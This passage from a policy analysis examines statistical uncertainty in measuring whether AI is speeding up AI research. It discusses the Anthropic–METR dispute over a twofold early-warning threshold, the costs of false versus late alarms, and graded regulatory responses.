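| 3 months | 0.64 | 1.6 standard errors |
| 6 months | 0.32 | 3.1 standard errors |
| 12 months | 0.16 | 6.3 standard errors |

These figures include only random errors in the two newer scores. METR's interval for Anthropic's latest year of progress, 1.5 to 2.8, is about twice as wide as the last row implies, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. More time between models doesn't remove errors in the scale itself.

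The baseline is uncertain too. If it also comes from two models about a year apart, its standard error is about 2.5 points a year, or 16 per cent. That raises the standard error of a fivefold ratio from 0.64 to about 1.0. For Mythos Preview, errors of this size would give a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.5 to 3.8 around the ratio of 2.7. That range makes a fivefold speed-up unlikely, but the true ratio could easily be above or below 2. Fitting the baseline to many models would make it more precise.

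When two models share some of their error, the difference between their scores is less uncertain. If a company's models all do unusually well on the same benchmark, part of that error cancels when an analyst subtracts one model's score from another's. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors lowers the standard error over three months from 0.64 to 0.45.

A one-time jump in scores raises the measured ratio even if the underlying pace hasn't changed. If a new model scores 6 points above an unchanged trend, the ratio over three months is about 2.5. For the ratio to reach 5, the jump would have to be 15.5 points, a full year's progress. An ordinary jump is therefore unlikely to trigger the fivefold rule, but it can trigger a twofold threshold over three months.

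### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records the change to the company's threshold. The private version put the speed-up from AI at just under twofold, and according to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

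Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that the model's ability to speed up research was "in line with current trends" and that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers. Both statements are compatible with a doubling in the rate of progress, because current trends may already be twice as steep as the old one, and AI can greatly speed up research without matching a human researcher.

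By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to declaring the threshold crossed, saying in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its investigation on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

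Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and did not declare the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision, though he agreed with the company's judgement on biological weapons and tentatively agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but the threshold doesn't require full automation.

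Part of the disagreement is about which past pace counts as the fastest sustained one. METR compared the latest year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. Using a faster part of that period as the baseline makes the speed-up smaller. With recent progress at 29 points a year, for example, a baseline of 15 gives a ratio of 1.9 and a baseline of 17 gives 1.7.

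The other part is the standard of proof. METR's main estimate was 1.9. If its interval keeps the same proportions, the whole interval would be above 2 only if the estimate rose to about 2.5, and below 2 only if it fell to about 1.4. Between those figures, the outcome depends on whether Anthropic has to prove that progress has doubled or that it hasn't.

Anthropic's wording favours Cotra's more cautious reading. The threshold applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubled rate, and AI has to be only a plausible cause. The estimate of 1.9 and the judgement of most of METR's team that the pace is about twofold come close to meeting the first condition. METR's opinion that AI caused most of the current acceleration supports the second. However, the measurements alone can't show that the rate of progress had passed 2. Anthropic could have made the dispute easier to settle by naming the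 baseline models, the index and the required level of confidence in advance.

### The costs of false alarms and delay

An alarm threshold should depend on how much harm a false or late alarm would do. A false alarm might delay a useful model or interrupt research, while a late one gives a company more time to build powerful systems without enough protection.

In this example, a regulator compares two models every three months, and the ratio has a standard error of 0.64. A lasting doubling begins once every five years on average. A false alarm costs $50 million, and each month of delay in detecting a real doubling costs $2 million, $10 million or $100 million. The calculation treats each check as independent.

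| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Average delay | Yearly cost at $2m a month | At $10m a month | At $100m a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14 months | 4 months | $45m | $51m | $120m |
| 2 | 4 years | 6 months | $14m | $24m | $132m |
| 2.5 | 26 years | 14 months | $7m | $30m | $278m |
| 3 | about 280 years | 51 months | $20m | $102m | $1,015m |

If each month that a doubling goes undetected costs $10 million, an alarm level of 2 is the cheapest of the four. At that level, the regulator expects 0.24 false alarms a year, which cost about $12 million. Doublings begin at a rate of 0.2 a year and take six months to detect, so the delays cost another $12 million a year. A level of 2.5 is cheaper if each undetected month costs only $2 million, and 1.5 is cheaper if it costs $100 million.

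Nobody knows these costs for AI research, and the cost of delay could be far larger than any in the table. But the example shows why the most natural number isn't necessarily the best alarm level. A regulator that wants to act on doublings should set the alarm below 2 if late action is very costly, because an alarm set at 2 will miss half of them at each check due to random error.

The cost of a false alarm also depends on the response. If an alarm only starts an audit that costs $1 million, 1.5 becomes the cheapest level in the table at $10 million a month.

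The table leaves out another delay in the fivefold rule. The newest model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so any speed-up from the model itself will appear only in its successors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives this as a reason to treat the rule as a minimum. By the time a fivefold speed-up has lasted three months, the company has made what used to be 15 months' progress. If safety testing normally takes six months, the models being tested could be behind the newest ones by what used to be more than two years' progress.

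### Acting on speed or on its cause

The common rule refers to a model that causes faster progress, but its formula measures only how fast progress is. The paper suggests checking the cause separately. Analysts could look for faster gains on benchmarks of AI research skill, or for a sudden increase in training or experiment compute that would explain the change without AI being the cause.

Anthropic has a good reason to ask what caused a speed-up. One that comes from hiring will fade when hiring slows, but AI that speeds up research may produce better AI that speeds it up further. Two companies with the same growth rate today could face very different risks next year. A threshold based on speed alone would not distinguish between them, and could penalise a company for a temporary catch-up with its rivals.

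But regulators can't wait for proof of the cause. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data and still described its estimate of AI's share as subjective. Other analysts have argued for a much smaller share. The company under investigation also holds most of the evidence, so if a threshold required proof of the cause, the company could avoid crossing it by keeping poor records or withholding evidence.

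Faster progress also creates some dangers whatever its cause. Hospitals and power companies have less time to fix their software before new models can attack it, and governments have less time to prepare for models that help with biological weapons. For these reasons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that a threshold based on speed is appropriate even when the cause is uncertain.

The two approaches can work together if speed triggers the first response and the cause determines what follows. If extra compute caused the acceleration, a regulator could limit the next expansion in compute. If AI caused it, the company could restrict its newest models' role in research or require people to review more of the models' work. Anthropic's requirement that AI be a plausible cause already comes close to this combination, as long as the company doesn't treat uncertainty about the cause as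 a reason to wait.

### Graded responses or a single trigger

A single trigger is simple to state and hard to reinterpret gradually. But it makes the whole response depend on small differences, such as whether an estimate is 1.97 or 2.03 when the threshold is twofold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a company whose model technically crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious risk that their rules miss. He would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because otherwise the commitment means little.

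Graded responses lower the stakes of the first crossing, so a company has less reason to dispute it. The table gives an illustrative set of responses. Its percentages assume the same errors as before and apply to a single check.

| Measured ratio | Response | Triggered with no change | Triggered by a doubling | Triggered by a fivefold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 over three months | Give an outside reviewer the scores of unreleased models | 22% | 78% | Almost always |
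| Above 1.5 over six months | Audit the causes and tighten security | 6% | 94% | Almost always |
| Above 4 over three months | Stop using the newest model for research until the audit ends | Almost never | 0.1% | 94% |

The first response catches most doublings quickly, and its frequent false alarms do little damage because a review takes little effort. The second uses more data before it imposes larger burdens. The third is so unlikely to be triggered by a false alarm that the company can act before it knows the cause.

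Unlike a single trigger, a graded response lets a company keep commissioning reviews without ever reaching the costly steps, particularly if it is allowed to choose new benchmarks or a new baseline after each review. The policy therefore has to set a deadline for each review and name the response that follows if the reviewer can't rule out a doubling by then.
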